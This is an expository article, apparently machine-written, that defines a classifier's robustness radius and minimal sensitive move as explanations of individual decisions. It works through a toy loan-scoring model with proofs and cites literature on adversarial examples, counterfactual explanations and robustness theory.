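# Robustness radius and minimal sensitive moves as explanations of a classifier's decisions

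## Classifiers, decision regions and distance between inputs

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label for it, such as "spam" or "not spam", "loan" or "no loan". When a bank uses one to turn down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know why her own application got that label. The robustness radius of her application shows how firm the refusal was, because no change to her figures shorter than that radius, in any direction, would have altered it. The minimal sensitive move is the smallest change that would have brought her to the line between refusal and approval, so it shows what the refusal depended on.

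Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives such an applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation under certain circumstances, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their example, she might want to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. That question is about changes to an input, so an exact answer requires defining what an input is and how to measure a change to it.

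### Scores and decisions

For most of these models, an input is a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as income, debt or age. An applicant with two features is a point in a plane, and one with fifty is a point in a fifty-dimensional space, where the same algebra applies. An image can be represented as a long list of pixel brightnesses. Categories such as marital status fit this format less well. Mullins (2019) observes in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* that many popular models treat discrete features as continuous.

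A made-up loan model will serve as the running example. It takes two features, income and debt, both in thousands, and computes

score = 3 × income − 4 × debt − 20.

The bank approves the loan when the score is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 120 − 120 − 20 = −20, so the bank refuses her. No real lender would use so crude a rule, but anyone can check every step by hand.

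Many classifiers first compute a score and then use it to choose a label. Günther and colleagues assume there are two labels, so the model outputs a number, such as a probability of repayment, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, describes the version for many labels, in which the model computes one score per label and chooses the label with the largest score.

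The decision is the label alone. With a debt of 30, an applicant whose income is 46 scores −2 and one whose income is 47 scores 1, and this 3-point rise changes the decision. A rise from −20 to −2 does not, since both scores mean refusal. The score is not a distance either. The refused applicant is 20 points short, and she could have made that up with 5 thousand less debt or with about 6.7 thousand more income.

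### Regions and boundaries

If each point in the plane is coloured by its label, the loan model becomes a map with two territories. Each territory is a decision region, the set of all inputs that receive the same label. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) defines the region of a label y in the same way, as {x : ŷ(x) = y}, where ŷ(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. Mullins goes further and identifies the classifier with the map. Formally, a classifier is then just a partition of space, however that partition was produced.

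In the loan example, the line 3 × income − 4 × debt = 20 divides the plane into two halves, which makes the model a linear classifier. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions such as "is income above 35?", has regions made of flat-sided blocks. Neural networks also have regions, but Mullins concedes that representing these networks as partitions is neither intuitive nor clear. Much simpler models can also have complicated regions. Günther and colleagues draw the regions of a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, and the border is so ragged that a person who has reached the favourable side can cross back by working more hours.

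The decision boundary is the set of points that have inputs of at least two labels arbitrarily close to them. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) first defines the boundary for each pair of labels. A point x is on the boundary between labels i and j if x has one of the two labels and, for every ε > 0, some input x′ less than ε away from x has the other. The whole boundary is the union of these pairwise boundaries. The loan model has only one pair of labels, and its boundary is the dividing line.

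Points on the line still get a label. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 scores exactly 0, so the bank approves her, although it would have rejected her with any more debt. The definition also doesn't require the boundary to be thin. Mullins mentions a classifier that separates the rational numbers from the irrational ones. Every number has numbers of the other kind arbitrarily near it, so the boundary is the entire number line. Such a classifier is unlikely to come up in practice.

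### Measuring a change

"Near" and "small" presuppose a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two inputs. The distance has to be zero from a point to itself and positive otherwise, it has to be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point can never be shorter than the direct route. For lists of numbers the usual source of a metric is a norm, a rule for the length of a change. The distance between two inputs is then the length of the change that leads from one to the other. Three norms account for most of the literature. For a change d with entries d₁, …, dₙ they are:

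- L1: ‖d‖₁ = |d₁| + … + |dₙ|, the sum of the changes to the separate features
- L2: ‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), the straight-line or Euclidean length
- L∞ ("L-infinity"): ‖d‖∞ = max(|d₁|, …, |dₙ|), the largest change to any one feature

Suppose the refused applicant had earned 3 thousand more and owed 4 thousand less, so that d = (3, −4). Her new score would be 129 − 104 − 20 = 5, so the change is a little more than she needed. Its L1 length is 3 + 4 = 7, its L2 length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and its L∞ length is 4. For any change, the L1 length is at least the L2 length, which is at least the L∞ length, and all three are equal when only one feature changes. The choice of norm can affect which change is smallest as well as how long that change is. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, leave the metric to the application and use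 Euclidean distance in their own analysis for mathematical simplicity.

The closed ball of radius r around an input x contains all inputs at distance r or less from x, and the open ball contains only those at distance less than r. In the plane, the L2 ball is a disk, the L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner.

The closed L∞ ball of radius 2 around the refused applicant contains every application with an income between 38 and 42 and a debt between 28 and 32. The most favourable of these, with an income of 42 and a debt of 28, scores −6, so the bank would refuse them all. At radius 3, the most favourable application has an income of 43 and a debt of 27 and scores 1, so the ball now contains an approval. The decision therefore stops being uniform at some radius between 2 and 3. Roughly speaking, that radius is the robustness radius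 s(x) in this norm. As the ball grows, it first touches the approval region at its boundary, which is the only place where the open and closed balls differ.

A ball includes changes in every direction, so requiring the same decision throughout it is much stricter than requiring the decision to survive typical changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of change on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1. Changes of about 0.063 per pixel (root mean square), computed for one network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as strong, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left accuracy at 51%.

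### What kind of explanation this is

A global explanation explains the whole model, and a local explanation explains one prediction. "A thousand of debt counts for more than a thousand of income" is global, because it is true of every applicant to the example bank. "With a debt of 25 she would have got the loan" is local, because it is about one applicant. Researchers often judge how understandable a model is by a global measure, such as the number of variables it uses. Sun, Wang and Rudin, in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, object that this has little to do with decisions, because a person affected by a decision does not care about variables that played no part in it. The radius and the move are local, since they describe one input and can differ from one applicant to the next.

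The other distinction is between a model's behaviour and its inner workings. Mullins uses "interpretability" for what people learn by inspecting a model's structure, such as the sign and size of a weight, and "explanation" for a reason why the model behaves as it does at a particular point. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that in the literature of the time "explanation" usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal logic. They proposed describing how the decision depended on outside facts instead. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. A statement of this form is a counterfactual explanation. The bank can give one without describing the model's internal variables, which may number in the millions, and while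 disclosing little of its algorithm.

The radius and the move describe a model's behaviour, because both depend only on the decision regions and the metric. Two models with the same regions have the same radius and the same moves at every input, even if one is a short formula and the other an enormous network. The distinction between a model's behaviour and its inner workings hardly matters for the loan model, since anyone who reads the formula can work out the behaviour. It matters a great deal for a large network, where an applicant who knows her radius and her move still knows nothing about how the network arrived at the label or whether the label was right. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and that the belief itself may be silly, as when someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn.

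*ABLE* (2025) describes a more common way to explain a classifier's behaviour near one input, which is to fit a simple model, such as a linear rule, to the classifier's outputs in the neighbourhood and use the model's coefficients as the explanation. The best-known method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). It relies on random perturbations of the input, so minor variations can produce a different explanation, and the simple model can also miss the true boundary. The radius and the move are defined by the boundary itself and don't require a simple model, but they do require finding the boundary.

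People can easily read too much into local accounts. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank advising a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also work, that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and perhaps that it applies to other people much like her. A single point on the far side of the boundary supports none of these assumptions, because they depend on the shape of the regions around her and around the suggested point, which she cannot see.

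### Where the idea came from

Both quantities are older than their use in machine learning. The stability radius appeared in numerical analysis in the early 1960s and became popular in control theory in the 1980s. In *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem*, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich describes it as the radius of the largest ball around a given point in which every point meets fixed stability conditions. He also quotes a 1998 paper by Paice and Wirth that equates a system's robustness with the size of the smallest destabilizing perturbation. The first description corresponds to the robustness radius and the second to the length of the minimal sensitive move. Such a measure suited control theory, which, as Safonov and Fan (1997) recall in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, had turned from optimality to robustness more than twenty years earlier. Control theorists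 typically study a system x′ = Ax, where the matrix A governs how the state x changes over time. *Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (2021) also calls the stability radius of such a system its "distance to instability". Work on computing these radii continues, for example in *Computation of structured stability radii for Dissipative-Hamiltonian systems* (2025). In control theory the perturbation changes the system, whereas with a classifier the model stays fixed and the input changes. A closer relative within machine learning is the margin, which in its geometric form is the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat surface, place that surface as far as possible from the nearest training points. In 2013, as Brau and colleagues recount, Biggio and co-workers showed that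 an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks with a perturbation found by solving a minimization problem. Independently, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change of smallest L2 length that would give an image a chosen wrong label. An exact search was too hard, but for every network and image they tried, their approximate search found an altered image that a person could barely tell from the original. They named these images adversarial examples. They were looking for a weakness in the networks, not explaining a decision to an applicant, but their problem of finding the closest input with another label is very nearly the same as hers.

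## The robustness radius: how far a decision stays the same

For the refused applicant, the decision stops being uniform at an L∞ radius somewhere between 2 and 3. The exact definition of this robustness radius, for any classifier f, input x and metric d, is

s(x) = sup { r ≥ 0 : f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r }.

Here "sup" means the supremum, the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. The set always contains 0, because the ball of radius 0 contains only x. A decision that is constant on one ball around x is also constant on every smaller ball around x, so the set is a range starting at 0, and s(x) is its upper end.

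We define s(x) as a supremum because there isn't always a largest radius that works. Take the rule "label 1 if x is at least 5, otherwise label 0" on the number line. The closed ball of radius 2 around the point 7 runs from 5 to 9, and all of it has label 1. Any larger ball includes numbers below 5, so 2 is the largest radius that works. Around the point 3, the closed ball of radius 2 runs from 1 to 5, and 5 has the other label. Every radius below 2 works, but 2 doesn't, so there is no largest one. The supremum is 2 for both points. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) uses open balls. The open ball of radius 2 around the point 3 excludes 5, so 2 is the largest radius that works there too.

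### The nearest input with another label

Wang and colleagues, who use the name "robustness radius", define it from outside the ball, as the shortest distance from x to an input with another label:

D(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

where "inf" is the infimum, the largest number that no member of the set falls below. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give both definitions in one equation, and the proof that they agree is short. Take any r below D(x). No input within distance r of x has another label, so this r works, and s(x) must be at least D(x). Now take any r above D(x). Some input closer than r has another label, so this r fails, and s(x) can be at most D(x). Hence s(x) = D(x).

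At r = D(x), the label may or may not stay the same throughout the ball. The nearest input to 3 with another label is 5, so the ball of radius 2 around 3 contains both labels. The point 7 has no nearest input with another label, because 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 get ever closer to 5 without reaching it, so the label stays the same throughout the ball of radius 2 around 7.

Because of this equality, the applicant can learn from a single number both how far off her figures could have been without changing the refusal and how close she was to an approval.

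### How the radius varies from input to input

The radius s(x) is 0 exactly when x lies on the decision boundary. If s(x) = 0, inputs with a different label from x lie arbitrarily close to it. Since x itself has the other label, two labels occur arbitrarily close to x, so x is on the boundary. Conversely, if inputs of two labels lie arbitrarily close to x, at least one of those labels differs from the label of x, so the label does not stay the same within any positive radius. Such an input is a sensitive point. One example is the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25, even though the bank approves her.

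When the inputs fill the whole space, s(x) is also the distance from x to the boundary. On a straight line from x to any input z with another label, the label changes from that of x at some point, which is on the boundary and no farther from x than z is. The boundary can't be closer to x than all the inputs with other labels, because every boundary point has some of them arbitrarily near it. This argument requires every point on the line to be a possible input. If all features are whole numbers, distinct inputs are at least 1 apart, so there is no boundary in this sense, although s(x) still exists.

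A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius everywhere, since every r works. Any other classifier has a finite radius at every input, because s(x) can't exceed the distance from x to any input with a different label.

The radius also changes slowly. Between two inputs x and y it differs by at most the distance between them:

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose x and y have the same label, and let z be any input with a different one. By the triangle inequality, s(x) ≤ d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Choosing z so that d(y, z) is as close as we like to s(y) gives s(x) ≤ d(x, y) + s(y), and exchanging x and y gives the other half of the claim. If x and y have different labels, each is an input with another label for the other. Both radii are then between 0 and d(x, y), so they can't differ by more than d(x, y). (For a constant classifier both radii are infinite and there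 is nothing to compare.)

If an applicant with a radius of 4 finds that she misreported her income by 1 thousand, her true radius is between 3 and 5. No narrower range is guaranteed to contain it. Brau and colleagues note that, for Euclidean distance, the radius changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere when the input moves straight towards or away from the nearest part of the boundary.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a classifier gives two inputs different labels, and each label stays the same within distance ε of its input, then the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the midpoint between them would be within ε of both inputs and would have to have both labels.

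### Exact formulas for a line and a circle

For a linear classifier the radius takes one line of arithmetic. Write the score as w·x + b, where w lists the weights and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The example bank has w = (3, −4) and b = −20. A change d to the input changes the score by w·d, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of w·d is at most ‖w‖₂ × ‖d‖₂. To bring the score to 0, the change must therefore have a length of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. A change of exactly this length is enough if it points straight at the boundary, so in the L2 norm

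s(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The refused applicant has a score of −20, and ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so her radius is 20/5 = 4. Reducing debt and raising income together is thus a shorter way to the line than changing either one alone. An applicant with the same debt but an income of 46 scores −2 and has a radius of 0.4.

With more than two labels, each label has its own weights and score. Ngnawé and colleagues give the distance to the boundary between the winning label i and a rival j as the difference between their scores divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂. The radius is the smallest of these distances. A lower-scoring rival can have a nearer boundary than the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up is 6 points behind the winner and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the boundary is 3 away. If another rival is 10 points behind but the difference has length 5, its boundary is only 2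 away.

The robustness radius is as easy to find for a circular boundary. Suppose a classifier gives label 1 inside a circle of radius R and label 0 outside it, and let x be an input inside the circle, at distance ρ from the centre. Every point outside is at least R from the centre, so by the triangle inequality it is at least R − ρ from x. Moving x straight outwards reaches the boundary after exactly this distance, so the robustness radius is s(x) = R − ρ. With R = 10, an input 7 from the centre has a robustness radius of 3. At the centre the robustness radius is R, and the boundary is equally near in all directions. For an input outside the circle, the formula is ρ − R.

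### Radius, confidence and correctness

A model's confidence can change enormously while the radius stays the same, even though people often take confidence as a sign of how firm a decision is. Suppose the bank divides every number in its scoring formula by 10, so that score = 0.3 × income − 0.4 × debt − 2. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, and the refused applicant still has a radius of 4, but her score is now −2 instead of −20. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, turns a score z into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It would put her chance of belonging with the approved applicants at about 2 in a billion with the original numbers and 12% with the smaller ones.

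Within a single two-label logistic model, though, confidence and radius do go together. Giraudon and colleagues derive an exact relation for correctly classified inputs. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen label, their formula amounts to

s(x) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) / ‖w‖₂.

Within the same model, a more confident decision therefore has a larger radius, but comparing radii between two models also requires the lengths of their weight vectors.

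In a neural network, the gap between the two highest scores doesn't always rank inputs in the same order as their radii. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if it does. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for any required radius, some cutoff on the gap separates the inputs that reach that radius from those that don't. They then estimated radii for 10,000 test images and compared the two rankings in networks trained to resist small changes. The agreement was strong for most networks, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, but clearly weaker for two. So in some networks the gap can stand in for the radius and takes less computation, but each network has to be checked. A limit on how fast the scores can change gives each input a certified radius, but it doesn't guarantee margin consistency, because an input with a larger gap can still be closer to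 the boundary than one with a smaller gap.

s(x) does not measure correctness, because its definition does not refer to the true label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a proof of robustness shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a constant classifier has an infinite radius however many of its answers are wrong.

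A classifier can also be mostly right and have almost no radius. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Wang and colleagues showed that, in regions where the same kind of input can have either label, its radius at any given point shrinks towards 0 as the training data grow, under mild conditions. This happens because examples of both labels turn up ever closer to the point. If 5% of labels deviate at random from the usual one, the classifier's accuracy still approaches 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 90%.

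Researchers who want a classifier to be both accurate and robust combine the two in one measure. Wang and colleagues define "astuteness" as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right with at least a given radius, while Giraudon and colleagues set the radius of every misclassified input to 0. The second convention would work poorly for explaining decisions. An applicant whom the bank refused by mistake still wants to know how close she was to approval, and she would take a radius of 0 to mean that she was on the decision boundary.

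### Worst-case changes and random ones

The radius depends on the most damaging direction, and in high dimensions a random change rarely points that way. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with d features, one typically has to go about √d times s(x) in a random direction before the decision changes.

For a linear classifier, only the part of a change that points directly at the boundary brings the input closer to it. A random change of length 1 is spread over d dimensions, so the part that points at the boundary is typically about 1/√d. For a digit image with 784 pixels, √784 = 28, so random noise may have to be about 28 times as long as the worst-case change to reach the boundary. The figure is rough because some random directions point more directly at the boundary than others.

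Fawzi and colleagues also consider the cases in between, where someone picks m directions at random and then looks for the worst change that combines them. The factor is then √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, a change 10 times the radius is enough to change the decision, and in an image that can still be too small to see. The theorem covers curved boundaries only if they bend very little relative to s(x), and this requirement gets stricter as d/m grows. The condition is demanding, but in their experiments the estimates were very accurate for the deep networks they tested.

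Giraudon and colleagues bound the probability that random noise changes a linear classifier's decision. If every feature shifts independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, this probability is at most exp(−s(x)² / (2ε²)), where s(x) is the L2 radius. For example, if one of those 784-pixel images has a radius of 1 and ε is 0.25, the noise is typically about four times as long as the radius, but the chance of a changed decision is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

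A decision can thus have a small radius and still be very stable under noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the geometry behind this for a classifier's errors, which in high dimensions can take up a small share of the space and still lie close to most points in it. This doesn't prove that robust image classification is impossible, because real images may be arranged in a way that avoids the problem.

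Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the radius, which measures the worst case, doesn't even rank inputs correctly by how well their decisions hold up under random changes. They give the example of a customer who objects after an insurer's model rejects them. The insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The relevant differences are measurement errors and other accidents, so they propose describing how likely each error is and computing the probability that the decision changes.

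This probability can differ between two inputs at the same distance from the boundary, because it also depends on the boundary's shape. For example, an input might have a radius of 2σ and normally distributed errors in two features, each with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the decision changes is about 2.3% if the boundary is a straight line, but about 13.5% if it is a circle centred on the input, because errors in any direction can then cross it.

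The direction of the likely errors also matters, even for a linear classifier. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants with the same figures and the same radius of 4. The bank knows the first applicant's debt exactly, but her income is uncertain with a standard deviation of 5 thousand, so her refusal has about a 9% chance of changing. The second applicant's income is known exactly and her debt has the same standard deviation of 5 thousand. Her chance is about 16%, because debt has the larger weight.

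Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 random errors for each test point in two small datasets, of iris flowers and of radar signals from the ionosphere. Ranking the test points by distance from the boundary gave a partly different order from ranking them by the probability that an error would change the decision. Far from the boundary that probability was already close to 0, so extra distance made no practical difference. Their method requires knowing which errors are likely, and its random sampling becomes unworkable with many features. The radius requires no such knowledge, but the insurer can't use it to work out how likely an accidental error was to change the decision.

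In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) argues that boundary distances capture only one aspect of robustness. He treats the minimal change as a quantity that varies across the data, and studies how the share of vulnerable inputs grows as the permitted change increases. This is more informative about a whole model than a single distance is. When s(x) is used to explain one decision, it describes only the worst case.

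### No single radius for every input

A bank might want to guarantee that no applicant's decision will change as long as their figures are off by less than some fixed ε. Wang and colleagues remarked that only a constant classifier can meet this guarantee. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves a general version of this claim as a special case of a wider result, using tools from the logic of knowledge.

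A behaviour is something a model does on an input, such as refusing a loan or classifying an image as a 2. A behaviour is robust if, whenever the model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every input less than ε away. It is trivial if the model shows it on all inputs or on none. The space of inputs is path-connected if a continuous path within it joins any two inputs. On such a space, only trivial behaviours are robust, for any metric and any ε > 0.

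The proof goes from a refusal to an approval in small steps. Suppose refusal were robust with ε = 1 thousand. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 is refused, so an applicant with the same income and a debt of 29.5 must be refused too, because the two are less than 1 apart. The same reasoning then applies to a debt of 29, and after ten steps it reaches a debt of 25, where the bank approves, contradicting the assumption. A smaller ε only means more steps. In general, the proof divides a path between an input that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't into steps shorter than ε, and reaches the same contradiction. Hornischer compares this to Timothy Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and passes between the two through moments too similar to tell apart.

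The same conclusion holds for lists of numbers, because the radius s(x) is 0 on the boundary and can grow no faster than the distance from it. For any ε > 0, some inputs therefore have a radius below ε. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a one-feature model that switches labels at about 0.6946. At the training example 0.7, the decision is stable for changes smaller than about 0.0054, but at the switching point it is not stable within any positive radius. The paper concludes that efforts to certify robustness are futile, but this follows only for claims about every possible input. The stability result at 0.7 still holds, and an explanation of a single decision needs that kind of result.

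The theorem is also less restrictive when there are gaps between inputs. Hornischer groups inputs into clusters whose members are all connected by steps shorter than ε. A robust behaviour must hold for every input in a cluster or for none, but it can differ between clusters. If all realistic pictures of cats were well separated from all realistic pictures of dogs, a classifier could be both robust and useful. But Hornischer finds it plausible, without arguing it at length, that realistic images form a connected space. Many tasks also have inputs that are very close together but have different correct labels.

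*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of robustness for a whole model. Researchers have found other ways to weaken the demand. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where the model's confidence exceeds some level. Leino and colleagues let the model decline to answer near the boundary. The example bank could do this by sending every application with a radius below 1 (a score between −5 and 5) to a loan officer. Refused and approved applicants would then always be at least 2 apart. However, the three-way decision has its own boundaries, so a small change could still move someone from "refused" to "referred".

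One of two weaker notions Hornischer discusses lets the distance depend on the input, so that each input needs only some positive ε, however small. This is equivalent to requiring s(x) > 0 wherever the model shows the behaviour. It doesn't depend on the choice of norm, but he considers it too weak. For example, a network might report a stop sign whenever its computed probability exceeds 0.9. If the probability varies continuously with the image, every image above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood that is also above 0.9, so all the network's stop-sign reports count as robust, however badly it was trained. If ε had to have a minimum size, the chain argument would apply again. Among the open questions, he suggests measuring the range itself instead of asking whether it exists. For a single input, this means computing s(x).

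His other alternative replaces the ball with probabilities. Inputs get a higher probability the closer they are to the original input, for instance from a normal distribution centred on it. A behaviour counts as robust at that input if the model shows it with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. Hornischer thinks this is a promising middle way but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. It resembles Scher and Trügler's proposal, and it can give non-trivial results, as he shows with a small two-state example. But the bank still couldn't keep its promise. If errors are normally distributed, an applicant just short of the line would still be refused with a probability only slightly above one half, so her refusal isn't robust at a threshold of 0.7 either.

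## The minimal sensitive move: the shortest way to the decision boundary

From her radius of 4, the refused applicant can see how far she was from the line between refusal and approval, but not which figures would have taken her there. For that she needs a sensitive move, which is a change d to an input x such that

s(x + d) = 0.

A sensitive move is minimal if no other sensitive move is shorter. Owing 5 thousand less is a sensitive move for her, but not a minimal one. In the L2 norm, her minimal move is (2.4, −3.2), or 2.4 thousand more income and 3.2 thousand less debt. With an income of 42.4 and a debt of 26.8, she scores 127.2 − 107.2 − 20 = 0, and the change has length √(5.76 + 10.24) = 4.

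Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for any linear classifier with score w·x + b:

d = −(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂² × w.

For the applicant, the minimal sensitive move is (20/25) × (3, −4). Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so her debt changes more than her income.

### Why the move is as long as the radius

Her minimal move has the same length as her radius. This holds for every classifier that uses at least two labels, not only for linear ones like the bank's, provided that the inputs fill a finite-dimensional space and a norm gives the length of a change.

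A sensitive move can't be shorter than s(x), because the radius can't fall by more than the distance travelled. In symbols, s(x) ≤ s(x + d) + ‖d‖, and s(x + d) is 0 for a sensitive move.

It remains to find a sensitive move no longer than s(x). For every positive whole number n, some input zₙ with another label is less than s(x) + 1/n away from x. As before, the straight line from x to zₙ contains a boundary point bₙ, which has s(bₙ) = 0 and is no farther from x than zₙ is. The points b₁, b₂, b₃, … all lie in one closed ball around x. In a finite-dimensional space this ball is compact, so a subsequence of the points converges to a point b. The distance from x to b is at most s(x), and s(b) = 0 because s is continuous. The change b − x is therefore a minimal sensitive move of length exactly s(x).

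There is no sensitive move if the classifier is constant or the features take only whole numbers, because then no point has s = 0.

The compactness step fails in infinitely many dimensions. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) gives an example that can easily be turned into a classifier. Suppose the inputs are infinite lists of numbers with a finite L1 length, and only the lists (2, 0, 0, …), (0, 3/2, 0, …), (0, 0, 4/3, 0, …) and so on have label 1. Their distances from the list of zeros are 2, 3/2, 4/3, …, so the list of zeros has a radius of 1, but every sensitive move from it is longer than 1. The example limits the proof but doesn't affect real classifiers, which take finite lists.

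In practice, debts can't be negative. The proof still holds if the permitted inputs include their own limits and every point on a straight line between two of them, but the formula for the move may lead to an input that isn't permitted. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores −15, and the formula would reduce her debt to −1.4. The nearest boundary point with a permitted debt has a debt of 0 and an income of about 6.7, so her minimal move is about 3.8 long instead of 3.

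### Reaching the boundary and crossing it

Under the rule "label 1 if x is at least 5, otherwise label 0", the minimal move from 3 is +2 and the minimal move from 7 is −2. Both end at 5, which has label 1, so the label changes for 3 but not for 7. There is no nearest input to 7 with another label, but 7 has a minimal sensitive move because the move only has to reach the boundary.

The same thing happens at the bank. An approved applicant with an income of 44.8 and a debt of 23.6 scores 20, so she is as far above the line as the refused applicant is below it. Her minimal move is (−2.4, 3.2), which ends at the same application as the refused applicant's move, with an income of 42.4 and a debt of 26.8. The bank approves that application, so she has to go at least slightly further to lose the loan.

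Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the minimal perturbation as the shortest change that alters the label. Strictly speaking, the approved applicant has no such change. The change given by their formula ends on the boundary, so their algorithm lengthens it by 2% to cross it. The refused applicant's move becomes (2.448, −3.264), which brings her score to 0.4. If the boundary has a sharp corner, continuing in the same direction can miss the other region, and crossing may then require a small sideways step.

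Making only part of a minimal move never changes the decision, a property *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) lists for minimal perturbations. After a fraction γ of the move, the radius is exactly (1 − γ) × s(x). It can't be smaller, because the radius falls by at most the distance travelled, and it can't be larger, because the rest of the move reaches the boundary. Halfway along her move, the refused applicant has an income of 41.2 and a debt of 28.4. Her score is −10 and her radius is 2.

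### The direction of the move

In the L2 norm, a minimal move meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. If it met the boundary at any other angle, sliding its endpoint slightly along the boundary would shorten it. *Revisiting DeepFool* uses this property, together with the property about fractions, to judge whether a perturbation an algorithm finds could be shorter.

A move can pass both tests and still be far from minimal. For an input 7 units from the centre of a circle of radius 10, the minimal move goes straight outwards and has length 3. The move in the opposite direction, through the centre to the far side, has length 17. It also meets the circle at a right angle, and no fraction of it changes the label.

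Anyone who knows the radius around x, and not only at x, can work out the move. Suppose that only one boundary point is nearest to x, and write ∇s for the gradient of s, the list of rates at which s changes with each feature. In the L2 norm the gradient has length 1 and points directly away from that nearest boundary point, so the minimal move is

d = −s(x) × ∇s(x).

For refused applicants at the example bank, s = 4 − 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt. The gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by −4 gives (2.4, −3.2) again.

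The formula requires a single nearest point because s has no gradient where there are several. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) gives a short proof. When x shifts slightly, its distance to each nearest point changes at a different rate, and the overall distance changes at the lowest of these rates. A single nearest point gives only one rate in each direction, but with two, the direction of the shift determines which rate is lowest, so the distance has a crease at x. Suppose a rule gives label 1 to the numbers from 4 to 10 and label 0 to all others. The radius rises steadily from 4 to 7 and falls steadily from 7 to 10. At 7 its slope is undefined, and there are two minimal moves, −3 and +3.

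### Where the move jumps

The centre of a disc has infinitely many minimal moves, one in each direction. The medial axis of a set consists of the points that have more than one nearest point in the set. *Nearest Ω-stable matrix via Riemannian optimization* (2020) gives the simple example of two points in a plane, whose medial axis is the line midway between them.

Suppose a second bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50 or a debt of at most 20, both in thousands. It refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30. She has two minimal moves: earning 10 more or owing 10 less. If her income were 40.1 and her debt still 30, her only minimal move would be to earn 9.9 more. If her income were 40 and her debt 29.9, it would be to owe 9.9 less. The last two applications are nearly identical and have the same radius, but an explanation that gave only the minimal move would mention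 just her income in one case and just her debt in the other.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, use the disc to show that tie-breaking can't fix this. The minimal move points right just to the right of the centre and left just to the left of it, so it jumps at the centre whichever move we assign there.

Ties are rare in the sense that an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on the medial axis. Noferini and Poloni derive the result behind this, which Erdős first proved in 1945, that the medial axis of any closed set has measure zero for Euclidean distance. Fokkema and colleagues reply that many more people can be affected than those on the axis, since everyone close to it has near neighbours who get very different advice. At the second bank, a change of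 1 thousand in L2 length can reverse the advice for any refused applicant whose distances from the two thresholds differ by less than about 1.4 thousand. In extreme cases, every input is close to a point where the advice jumps.

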